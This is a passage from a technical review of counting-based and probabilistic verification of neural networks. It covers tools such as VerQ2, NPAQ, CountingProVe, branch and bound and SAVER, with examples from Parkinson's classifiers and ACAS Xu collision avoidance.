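VerQ2 first counts the inputs in the region, then goes through the network one neuron at a time. For each neuron it writes the weighted sum *s* in terms of the unknown inputs.

Multiplying two numbers that each have 4 binary places gives a result with 8, so the network has to round. For example, 2.75 × 1.4375 becomes 44 × 23 = 1,012, in units of 1/256. Dividing by 16 gives 63.25, which rounds to 63, or 3.9375. VerQ2 expresses this rounding as a pair of inequalities. The sum *s* rounds to the integer *n* exactly when

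16*n* − 8 ≤ *s* < 16*n* + 8.

For *n* = 63 the limits are 1,000 and 1,016, and 1,012 lies between them.

A ReLU neuron in an exact network has two branches, but one in a quantized network has three, because its output cannot exceed the largest number that fits in 8 bits:

- If *s* < 8, the sum rounds to 0 or less, and the neuron outputs 0.
- If *s* ≥ 2,024, the sum rounds to 127 or more, and the neuron outputs 127, which stands for 7.9375.
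- Otherwise, the neuron outputs a new unknown *n*, which the inequalities above tie to *s*.

The output neurons have no ReLU, so their lower limit is −8 instead of 0. An analysis that used exact fractions would treat a neuron with a sum of 5, or about 0.02, as on, but rounding turns it off in the device.

For each branch, VerQ2 uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any input in the region can reach it. If none can, VerQ2 drops the branch and everything beyond it. If Z3 cannot determine this, VerQ2 keeps the branch. Keeping an unreachable branch does not change the count, because the branch's constraints stay in the path condition and no input can satisfy that condition.

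After the last neuron, VerQ2 adds the condition that the network gives the wrong class, then counts the solutions. Each input allows only one value for each *n*, so the extra unknowns do not increase the count. The total over all paths is the number of misclassified inputs in the region.

With three branches per neuron, a network of *N* neurons can require up to about 3ᴺ solver calls, or roughly 4 × 10²⁹ for a network with 60 hidden neurons and two output neurons. Downing and colleagues report that the actual number is far lower because many branches are impossible in a small region.

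### Two ways to avoid calling the solver

Checking whether branches are possible takes most of VerQ2's time, so the tool tries two quicker checks before it calls Z3.

VerQ2 tracks whether each number could be negative, zero, or positive. A hidden neuron's output is never negative, so if the next neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, its sum must be negative. VerQ2 can then take the first branch without calling Z3 or adding the constraint to the path condition. But when some weights are positive and others negative, signs alone usually can't determine the branch, because the result depends on which terms are larger.

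VerQ2 also keeps one example input that follows the path so far. The three branches cover every possibility, so the example must follow one of them, which proves that branch is possible. In the network with 16 inputs, suppose the example is (3, 1). The difference is 2, so the neuron can be on, and Z3 only has to check whether it can also be off. Putting known numbers into an inequality is much faster than solving it.

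On networks for the Iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements, each check saved time by itself, the two together saved more, and the benefit grew with the number of neurons. The gains on medical networks were modest. VerQ2 ran 1.43 times as fast on average for Parkinson's disease and 1.13 times as fast for breast cancer, excluding tests that timed out both with and without the checks. One extra neuron can triple the number of paths, so speed-ups of this size do little to make larger networks feasible to analyse.

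### Why VerQ2 uses two counters

VerQ2 counts the inputs in the whole region with the tool ABC. ABC builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads numbers digit by digit and accepts only solutions, and then calculates how many solutions the automaton accepts. To count the misclassified inputs at the end of each path, VerQ2 uses Z3 in a loop. Z3 finds a solution, VerQ2 excludes it, and Z3 searches again until none are left.

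The constraints on a region are simple, such as a lower and an upper limit for each measurement, but they have many solutions. ABC counted each test region in 0.01 seconds, while the loop took up to 80 seconds for a region of a few thousand inputs. The constraints at the end of a path are complicated because they describe the whole network, but they may have few solutions if the network is nearly robust. On 160 tests with Iris networks, the loop averaged 49 seconds and ABC averaged 265. Two other counters, Barvinok and LattE, could not finish even simple cases in an hour.

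Downing and colleagues conclude that the loop is the better choice for the paths, but it was not better on every network. Adding up their results by the number of hidden layers gives a different picture:

| Hidden layers | Tests | Exact answers from Z3 loop | Exact answers from ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 27 | 40 |

ABC gave an exact answer in all 100 tests on the deeper networks, while the loop gave one in only 75. A tester who has a deeper network and time to wait might do better with ABC.

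The choice also affects what an unfinished count means. The loop counts misclassified inputs, so if it stops early, the true number is at least as high as the count, and the result is an upper bound on robustness. ABC counted correctly classified inputs in these tests, so its unfinished counts are lower bounds on robustness. Both bounds are sound, but a safety argument needs the lower bound, because it guarantees that the network correctly classifies at least a certain share of the region. An upper bound can only show that a network is not robust enough. VerQ2 uses the loop, so its unfinished results are all upper bounds.

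### Two classifiers for Parkinson's disease

The value of counting is clearest in a comparison of two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 neurons, and Network B has two hidden layers of 15. Downing and colleagues took data from a patient with the disease, let two of the measurements each take any of their 33 possible values, and kept the other 20 fixed, which gives a region of 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. They also calculated the robustness of both networks over 11 such regions.

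| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.21% | 89.47% | B |
| Misclassified inputs near one patient | 12 | 273 | A |
| Average robustness, 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 | B |
| Lowest robustness, 11 regions | 0.427 | 0.749 | B |

Near this one patient, B makes almost 23 times as many mistakes as A, but B does better on the other three measures. The 273 mistakes are B's worst result, because 1 − 273/1,089 is 0.749. In a different region, A gets more than half of the inputs wrong.

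Downing and colleagues leave the choice between the networks to the developer, who may care most about overall robustness or about one important case. For a screening program that sees many people, B looks like the better choice. For a device that one patient wears for years, the region around that patient's own measurements matters more, and A is much better for the patient considered here. A single robustness score for each network would not show that the better choice depends on the use.

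The decimals make the differences in accuracy and average robustness look more certain than they are. The two accuracies match 16 and 17 correct answers out of 19, so the networks' scores may differ by a single recording. Leaving out each network's worst region raises A's average robustness to 0.952 and B's to 0.975, which more than halves the gap. VerQ2's counts within each region are exact, but 11 regions are a small sample of patients.

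It is also doubtful that all 273 answers are mistakes. Letting a measurement take any value in its range is a large change, and a real person with the new values might be healthy, just as the region around the 9.5 kg parcel included heavy parcels. Some combinations of values may also never occur in a human voice. The count doesn't separate out these cases, though a doctor could judge whether particular combinations make sense.

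A computer can run 1,089 inputs through a network this small in a fraction of a second, so the example does not show that anyone needs VerQ2, either. Symbolic analysis becomes worthwhile only when there are too many inputs to try.

### Regions with billions of inputs

Downing and colleagues therefore ran 160 tests on much larger regions. They trained 16 networks on the Parkinson's data, with 15 to 70 hidden neurons each, and chose 10 regions for each network. In every region, 11 of the 22 measurements could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each of those 11 could take only seven or eight values, but there were billions of combinations. VerQ2 was limited to 30 minutes per test.

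| Result | Tests | Average time, VerQ2 | Estimated time to try every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: no misclassified inputs | 114 | 56 seconds | 22 hours |
| Exact: some misclassified inputs | 5 | 74 seconds | 25 hours |
| Upper bound on robustness | 41 | 18 minutes | 25 hours |

One of the five regions best shows the value of VerQ2's exact counting. It contains 2,951,578,112 inputs, and the network misclassifies exactly 374 of them, or about one in 7.9 million. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 24 million random samples for a 95% chance of finding even one of them.

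Only these five tests produced information that a yes-or-no verifier could not. For the 114 fully robust regions, the complete answer is that no misclassified inputs exist, which an ordinary verifier for quantized networks could in principle have established. VerQ2 gets the full answer when there are very few misclassified inputs or none, but usually fails to when there are more.

The comparison with trying every input also deserves some caution. Downing and colleagues estimated the time for these tests by multiplying the average time per input by the size of the region, without running them to the end. Their figures imply a speed of roughly 35,000 inputs a second. Networks this small need only one or two thousand multiplications per input, so a graphics processor could probably test three billion inputs in minutes.

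The advantage of symbolic analysis would be much clearer if all 22 measurements could vary. Even with seven values each, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than a century to try them all. VerQ2's method does not rule out such a region, but more neurons could switch on or off in it, so VerQ2 would have more paths to follow.

### When sampling does better

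Downing and colleagues also compared VerQ2 with their own version of the sampling tool PROVERO. Because PROVERO only tests a threshold, they ran it repeatedly, narrowing the range each time.

VerQ2 was clearly better in the 119 tests with exact answers. PROVERO used its full 30 minutes and still left a range of 0.00195, with a small chance of error. In a region of three billion inputs, a range that wide covers almost six million, so PROVERO could not have distinguished 374 misclassified inputs from none. PROVERO ran that long partly because it was set to keep halving the range until the width was 0.001 or less, so a tester who would accept 0.002 could have stopped sooner.

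The other 41 tests favour PROVERO more than Downing and colleagues suggest. VerQ2's upper bound on robustness was 0.056 higher on average, which they describe as not much higher. In a region of three billion inputs, however, 0.056 amounts to 168 million misclassified inputs. VerQ2 cannot find nearly that many because its loop finds them one at a time. In one of the 41 regions, it had found 10,179 among 3.86 billion inputs when it stopped, so it reported that robustness was at most 0.9999974. A reader could easily mistake this bound for a nearly perfect score, but the true value may be far lower.

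Plain random sampling did worse than PROVERO did here. *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Downing, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which sampling and symbolic analysis had the same amount of time for each test. Symbolic analysis did better in more than half of the tests, by either giving an exact answer or finding more misclassified inputs.

These results support Downing and Bultan's proposal to combine the two approaches. A tester could start with a few thousand random samples, which take less than a second on such a network, and run VerQ2 only if the network misclassifies few or none of them.

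### Counting in one-bit networks

Counting began with binarized networks, which are more heavily quantized. Every weight is −1 or 1, and each neuron outputs a single bit. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) used these restrictions to turn a whole network into one logical formula. Their tool, NPAQ, adds the property of interest to the formula and then counts the solutions.

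Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting for these networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, so NPAQ settles for an approximate count. It adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half, until few enough remain to list. If 50 solutions remain after 6 such constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2⁶, or 3,200. The result *r* comes with a guarantee about the true count *c*:

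*c*/(1 + ε) ≤ *r* ≤ (1 + ε)*c*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where the tester chooses ε and δ. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a true count of 374 would give an answer between 208 and 673 at least 80% of the time. That sounds imprecise, but the error is proportional to the count, however small the count is. PROVERO's margin is a fixed share of the region, which is why it cannot resolve 374 inputs among three billion.

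NPAQ handled networks with up to 51,410 weights and biases, compared with about 1,500 in the Parkinson's Network A. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 problems within the 24-hour limit for each. Baluta and colleagues also used it to test two kinds of training meant to protect networks against adversarial examples. Unexpectedly, the protected networks were less robust than the ordinary one.

They also examined networks with a hidden "trojan", meaning someone has trained them to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture. The trojan's success rate on test pictures could differ greatly from its success rate over all possible pictures containing the pattern, which is a reason not to rely on a test set alone. But nearly all of those pictures are meaningless, so the rate on test pictures may still be closer to what an attacker would achieve.

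### Progress since VerQ2

The most substantial recent advance is also for binarized networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a counter that works on neurons directly. Earlier tools translate each neuron into many small logical conditions, so even a few hundred neurons can produce millions of them. The new counter also writes a proof that a separate program checks.

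Yang and colleagues tested the new tool on 960 robustness problems that Baluta's group had published. Within the time limit, it produced answers with checked proofs for 827 of them, compared with 41 for the earlier method. Ganak, a leading exact counter, solved 424 but produced no proofs. The proofs also exposed a subtle bug in the new tool's own solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. VerQ2 has no comparable check, so its users have to trust that Z3, ABC and VerQ2's own code are free of such bugs.

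Yang and colleagues name networks with more than one bit as future work. Most research on those networks still addresses yes-or-no questions. For example, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) treats verification as a search for any solution to a set of constraints. VerQ2 may therefore still be the only tool made to count the inputs that these networks misclassify.

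A different line of work could change that. In *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT*, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026) turn an entire ReLU network into one logical formula, as NPAQ does, but allow any fractions as weights. They want to calculate the network's average output, which has uses in physics and engineering. To do this with a counter, they add an extra unknown *t*, a whole number that is at least 0 and less than the output. If the output is 5, *t* has five possible values, so counting all the pairs of input and *t* gives the sum of the outputs. Replacing the condition on *t* with one on the class should let the counter count misclassified inputs instead.

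The tests so far cover only tiny networks. One has eight inputs and a single hidden neuron, and its output is above zero for only about one input in ten million. Counting with Ganak gave the average output to within 1.5% in about 4 seconds, while random sampling in a similar time was off by 48%. Another network has 17 hidden neurons, and its output is above zero just as rarely. On that network, counting was off by 46% and sampling by 24%.

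Network size is the main obstacle for all these tools. The largest networks in the VerQ2 tests had 70 hidden neurons, while the traffic-sign classifier that MuL2 tested has 10,000. Recent theoretical progress does not yet remove this obstacle. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves that the time needed to count a formula's solutions can grow more slowly than exponentially, and OpenAI independently proved a similar result. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to trying every possibility on any formula that would fit in a computer's memory.

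### Every input counts the same

Network size aside, a count of misclassified inputs does not directly measure a patient's risk, because VerQ2 and NPAQ give every input in a region equal weight, even though small measurement errors may be much more common than large ones. Baluta and colleagues point out that a counter could weight inputs differently, but they left this for later work.

VerQ2 would report 374 misclassified inputs whether they all lay at the far edge of their region, where a real recording would almost never fall, or close to the patient's own measurements, where a slightly noisy microphone could produce one.

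## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a count to a probability

Weighting each input by how often it occurs turns a count like VerQ2's into a probability. Many researchers studying this step test their methods on ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that advise uncrewed aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, compared with at most 70 in VerQ2's tests. However, each has only five inputs, and some of the methods exploit the small number of inputs.

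According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the designers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks to replace the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of those had gone wrong, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about two in a million.

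Each network's inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) determine which network runs. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, with the lowest score marking the best: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second).

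Researchers have checked these networks against a list of standard properties. One of them, φ₂, requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Write *y*₀ for the score of "clear of conflict" and *y*₁ to *y*₄ for the scores of the turns. The safety limit is then

*y*₀ < max(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄).

It applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 10.6 miles) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second (41 miles an hour), while the aircraft itself flies at at least 1,145 feet per second (780 miles an hour). The two directions can take any value.

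### One counterexample per network

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that it can handle ReLU neurons. It searches the region for a violation, and either returns one or establishes that there are none. Katz and colleagues ran it on the 36 networks that take over after the previous advice was a turn. One network passed. The other 35 failed, and finding a violation took an average of 39 minutes for each. (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give the number of failing networks as 34.)

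This does little to help a developer choose among the networks, because 35 of them get the same answer. In later exact counts, violations made up 0.15% of the region for one of these networks and 2.20% for another, nearly 15 times as much.

The answer also doesn't show whether the violations matter. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of φ₂ were acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation that Reluplex found for another property, φ₈, was more useful. It revealed a real disagreement between a single network and the lookup table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

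φ₂ is nevertheless the property that researchers usually count, probably because so many networks break it. The percentages below are therefore a good test of the counting methods and a poor guide to the danger of flying with ACAS Xu.

### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues call the counting task #DNN-Verification. Given a network, a region of inputs and a condition that makes an output unsafe, the task is to count the inputs in the region that lead to an unsafe output. They call the unsafe share of the region the violation rate. For a classifier whose unsafe outputs are the wrong classes, the violation rate is 1 minus quantitative robustness.

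They prove that the problem is #P-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and #P is the class of problems that ask how many such solutions there are. A #P-complete problem belongs to #P and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in #P, but nobody has found one.

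The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "*a* or *b*". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

equals 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 if both are false. A network can calculate one such expression for each clause and add them up, and the sum equals the number of clauses only when the whole formula is true. If the tester declares that output unsafe, every unsafe input is a solution of the formula. Anyone who could count unsafe inputs quickly could therefore count the solutions of any formula quickly.

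This result concerns the hardest cases, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that it does not determine which problems people can solve in practice. In the experiments of Marzari and colleagues, though, their exact method was slow. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. On networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, this took between three and four hours. With five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours, and it did not finish on ACAS Xu either.

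They therefore built an approximate counter, CountingProVe. It samples violations, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is simple enough to count exactly in a fraction of a second. Each violation has probability ½ of being kept at each cut, so after *s* cuts the counter multiplies its result by 2ˢ. This estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven, but a single run can be far too high. To get a lower bound on the number of violations, CountingProVe lowers each estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

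Each run on ACAS Xu took about four hours. For one network, the method put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with a stated confidence of 99%, although it guarantees each end separately at 99.2%, so the guarantee for both together is nearer 98.4%. This interval is much more informative than a single counterexample. However, the intervals are too wide for choosing the safest of several networks, which is a use Marzari and colleagues suggest for counts. All five intervals listed for φ₂ include every value from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the five networks could have identical rates.

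### Splitting the region until the pieces are settled

Boetius and colleagues combine a similar search with a probability distribution over the inputs. Their method is a form of branch and bound, a general technique that divides a problem into parts and discards each part once it can prove the answer there. It starts with the whole region and calculates limits on the network's output. If every output in a piece must be safe, the method adds the piece's probability to a safe total, and if every output must be unsafe, to an unsafe total. It splits any other piece in two. At every moment the true probability of a violation, *p*, satisfies

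unsafe total ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − safe total.

Suppose that *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the output ReLU(2*x* − 1) is unsafe above 0.5. Over the whole region the output can be anything from 0 to 1, so nothing is settled. Two splits settle everything:

| Split | Piece | Output | Result | Bounds on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | Safe | |
| | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Undecided | 0 to 0.5 |
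| Second | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | Safe | |
| | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Unsafe | exactly 0.25 |

(The output at *x* = 0.75 is exactly 0.5, which is still safe, but a single point has probability zero.)

The second split gives an exact answer because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs happens to fall exactly where the range is cut. If outputs were unsafe above 0.6, the boundary would be at *x* = 0.8, and repeated halving never cuts there. The bounds would then be 0 to 0.25 after two splits, 0.125 to 0.25 after three and 0.1875 to 0.25 after four, narrowing toward 0.2.

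For a network with more than one neuron, the simplest way to find limits on the output is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron forward from layer to layer. The resulting limits can be much too wide. If two neurons both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Boetius and colleagues use a method called CROWN, which bounds each neuron with straight lines. For a sum *s* between −3 and 2, for example, ReLU(*s*) is never below 0 or above 0.4*s* + 1.2. Because these limits still depend on the input, the two neurons in the earlier example cancel out. Smaller pieces give tighter limits with either method.

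The method takes the undecided pieces with the largest probability first, since settling those would narrow the bounds most. It chooses which input to split by making a rough calculation for each one and picking the most promising.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound and that they converge on the true probability under mild conditions, given suitable rules for choosing splits. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program does not yet correct for rounding errors, a weakness it shares with Reluplex.

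### From ten seconds to an hour

For φ₂, Boetius and colleagues assumed that every input in the region is equally likely, so the probability of a violation equals the violation rate. They compared their bounds with exact rates from ProVe_SLR, a later counting tool by Marzari and others.

| Previous advice, seconds to loss of vertical separation | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
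|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left, 5 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| Strong left, 100 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| Strong right, 80 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After an hour, the three ranges no longer overlap, which proves the order of the networks. That run used a ten-year-old, four-core processor without a graphics card, while the exact counts came from a much newer machine that had one.

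However, running for an hour instead of a minute narrowed the gap between the bounds by a factor of only 2.6 to 7.4. At that pace, the method will not show that a rate is below 10⁻⁹, the baseline the National Academies committee mentions, unless it can establish that almost the entire region is safe.

Boetius and colleagues also compared their branch-and-bound method, whose bounds are certain, with ε-ProVe, which gives an upper bound that is correct with 99.9% confidence. Branch and bound reached a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases. In the other 23, ε-ProVe was faster, gave a tighter bound, or both.

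Branch and bound splits the inputs, whereas VerQ2 splits on the behaviour of each neuron, so different things slow them down. Boetius and colleagues tested branch and bound on networks of up to 10,000 neurons that predict income from census data. Network size made little difference to the running time, but the number of inputs made a large difference. With seven inputs the method took less than half an hour, and with eight it did not finish within an hour. The result about network size may not hold elsewhere, because the larger networks were no better at predicting income than the smaller ones, and their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

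### Paths, stars and hulls

An alternative is to follow the network's paths and add up their probabilities. Hayes Converse and colleagues did this in 2020 with a tool called SpaceScanner, and they call the approach probabilistic symbolic analysis. The tool combines concrete runs with symbolic analysis to divide the inputs into non-overlapping regions, then calculates each region's probability. They tested it on one ACAS Xu network. Starting from 25 encounters, they let the intruder's distance and direction vary by up to 5% of their full ranges and bounded the probability of each of the five pieces of advice.

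SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on average for each of these 125 problems. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment using branch and bound on a weaker computer, and the average was 21 seconds. They had to choose their own 25 encounters because the training data is not public, but the different encounters are unlikely to explain a more than 90-fold difference.

Another 2020 study, *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis*, uses importance sampling, which draws extra samples where they are most informative and then weights them to correct for the imbalance. Its ACAS Xu example has a single hidden layer of five neurons, which shows how small path-based problems had to be. In ordinary programs, an analysis can often split the constraints into groups that involve different inputs and solve each group separately. It usually can't do this for a neural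 network, because every neuron tends to depend on every input.

Star sets follow the paths more compactly. A star set describes a region as a centre plus variable amounts of fixed directions, with inequalities limiting those amounts. In the one-neuron example, the region is *x* = 0.5 + 0.5*a*, with *a* between −1 and 1, so the neuron's sum, 2*x* − 1, equals *a*. When the neuron is on, the output is also *a*, and it is unsafe for *a* above 0.5, which is a quarter of the range. Splitting once, on the neuron, gives the exact answer of 0.25, and one split would also give an exact answer for an awkward limit like 0.6. However, each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of stars.

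ProbStar, a 2023 tool that works only on ReLU networks, attaches a normal distribution to the amounts. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) compares ProbStar with its own method, a variant of branch and bound. A probabilistic hull is a box in the input space whose probability is easy to calculate because its sides line up with the normal distribution.

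The method uses samples to decide where to cut an undecided box, rather than halving it. It samples inputs from the box, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie close to the safety limit, and uses them to build a regression tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no cuts that separate high values from low ones, so the cuts tend to follow the safety boundary. CROWN then checks each new box. An unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make its bounds wrong, because the samples affect only where the cuts go.

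Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks. These are the bounds on the probability of a violation for three of them:

| Previous advice, seconds to loss of vertical separation | Hulls | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict, 40 | 0.00–1.53% | 47 s | 0.28–6.63% | 316 s |
| Weak left, 1 | 0.84–7.59% | 241 s | 1.96–10.75% | 430 s |
| Weak right, 0 | 2.79–7.67% | 190 s | 3.05–8.61% | 274 s |

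The hulls gave a narrower range than ProbStar on all nine networks and took less time, although only the hulls ran on a graphics card. They also always gave the tighter upper bound on violations, which is the bound that matters for a safety argument. ProbStar gave the tighter lower bound on eight networks and tied on the other. If both sets of bounds are sound, a tester can run both tools and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. For the middle network, that would give a range from 1.96% to 7.59%.

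Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine. The method of Boetius and colleagues might still have finished, because it chooses which side of a piece to split by the expected effect, while the basic version always halves the longest side. The comparison also leaves out the bounds that branch and bound had reached when time ran out.

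These percentages also can't be compared with those of Boetius and colleagues, because the input distributions differ and the property may differ too. Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which would count the best advice about a distant, slow intruder as unsafe. This could be an error in the description, but a reader would have to check their code to find out.

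More inputs remain a problem for hulls too, because halving every input once produces 32 pieces for five inputs and 512 for nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. ProbStar's gap was wider, at 36 to 83 points.

### How many samples would do?

A tester can avoid splitting altogether by drawing random inputs from the distribution and counting the violations. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a toolbox that calculates how many samples this takes. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most β of being further off, it requires

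*N* ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the number of samples *N* is 3,800,452. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would multiply *N* by 100, whereas raising the confidence to 99.99% would increase it by only about 30%. *N* does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

PROVERO's simplest method needs over 55 million samples to test a threshold with a margin of 0.001 and a 1% chance of error. An estimate accurate to within half that margin would answer the same question and, by SAVER's formula, would need about 10.6 million samples.

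SAVER also offers a method that needs only 12,510 samples to show, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of outputs are safe. It needs so few because it finds the worst output in the sample and guarantees that nearly all outputs are no worse, rather than estimating the violation rate. If any sampled output breaks the limit, the method cannot certify that limit, but it reports how far the limit would have to move.

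Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues did not use the ACAS Xu networks. Their first example is a network with four inputs and two layers of ten neurons, whose outputs should stay within 20,000 of zero with a probability of 99.9%. Both methods confirmed this and then tightened the limit, to about 16,200 with the small sample and about 770 with the large one. The large sample guarantees a probability of only 99.8% for the second limit, because the estimate may be off by 0.001, which is as large as the permitted violation rate.

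For φ₂, sampling seems the better choice. Running 3.8 million inputs through an ACAS Xu network takes about 50 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The result would be accurate to 0.1 percentage points, about as good as the best of the one-hour bounds. Boetius and colleagues reply that bounds that are certain to hold are preferable in high-risk uses. They are clearly right for a region that is entirely safe, since no sample can prove that it is. When violations make up 1% or 2% of the region, a 0.1% chance of a wrong estimate is probably a smaller concern than the assumed distribution, which could be wrong by much more.

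### The same network under another distribution

If high values of *x* are more common in the one-neuron example, with a probability density of 2*x*, the chance that *x* lies below a value *c* is *c*², so the chance that it lies above 0.75 is 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375. If low values are more common, with a density of 2(1 − *x*), the chance that *x* lies above 0.75 is 0.25², or 0.0625.

| Distribution of *x* | Bounds after first split | Probability after second split |
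|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High values more common | 0 to 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| Low values more common | 0 to 0.25 | 0.0625 |

All three rows use the same network, limit, unsafe inputs and pieces, but the probability varies by a factor of seven because each row assumes a different input distribution. Each probability is exact for its own distribution and wrong for the other two, so a proof that a bound is sound does not protect against choosing the wrong distribution.

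Whether a piece is safe does not depend on the distribution, so a tool that saves its settled pieces can recalculate the bounds for a new distribution by adding up the new weights. A tester who is unsure of the distribution can also allow for some error. If the true density is nowhere more than *k* times the assumed one, the true probability is at most *k* times the calculated upper bound. For example, the density 2*x* is never more than twice the uniform density, so the probability under it is at most twice the uniform answer of 0.25, or 0.5. The true value is 0.4375.

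The methods also accept different input distributions. Branch and bound must calculate the exact probability of a box. Boetius and colleagues show that this is possible for many common distributions, including normal distributions with correlated inputs, which they handle by adding a layer to the front of the network. Li and colleagues consider only normal distributions. Sampling needs only a source of inputs, so a tester could draw them from a flight simulator or recorded encounters without writing down a formula for the distribution.

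None of the ACAS Xu figures above is based on such data. Boetius and colleagues use equal weights, which make an intruder directly behind the aircraft as likely as one directly ahead, although a slow intruder behind a fast aircraft is no threat. Li and colleagues choose normal distributions because they are popular models of noise, which makes them better suited to modeling sensor errors around one known encounter than to modeling which encounters will occur. The importance-sampling study uses a standard normal distribution for every input.

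The violation rate over all encounters also depends on how likely an encounter is to fall in the region. A rate of 2.20% means that 2.20% of the encounters in the region would be violations if all of them were equally likely. An encounter is in the region only if the aircraft flies at roughly the speed of sound past something moving no faster than a car. If one encounter in 10,000 were like that, and the network in question were in use each time, the rate over all encounters would be about 2 in a million.

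The network in use depends on ACAS Xu's previous advice. That advice also affects where the aircraft flies next, and therefore the next inputs. So a distribution fitted to flights under the old lookup table may not describe flights under the networks that replace it.

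## Driving: when small errors build up

Checking φ₂ tests one piece of advice at a time, although each turn also changes what ACAS Xu's sensors detect next. A driving model's decisions also change its next input, many times a second. If it steers slightly wrong, the car moves slightly off course, the camera records a different view, and the model bases its next decision on that view.

In open-loop evaluation, the tester runs the model on recordings of a human driver and compares its outputs with what the driver did. If the model steers left where the driver went straight, the next frame still shows the road from the driver's position. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, usually in a simulator that calculates where each decision takes the car and renders the next view from there. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*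 (2026), a survey, points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

In a closed loop, a safety limit can apply to the vehicle instead of the model's output. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes software that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate the distance from the centreline. The aircraft's true distance must stay within 5 metres, so a poor estimate matters only if it causes the aircraft to exceed that limit. Similarly, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck may still keep a safe distance from it.

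### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

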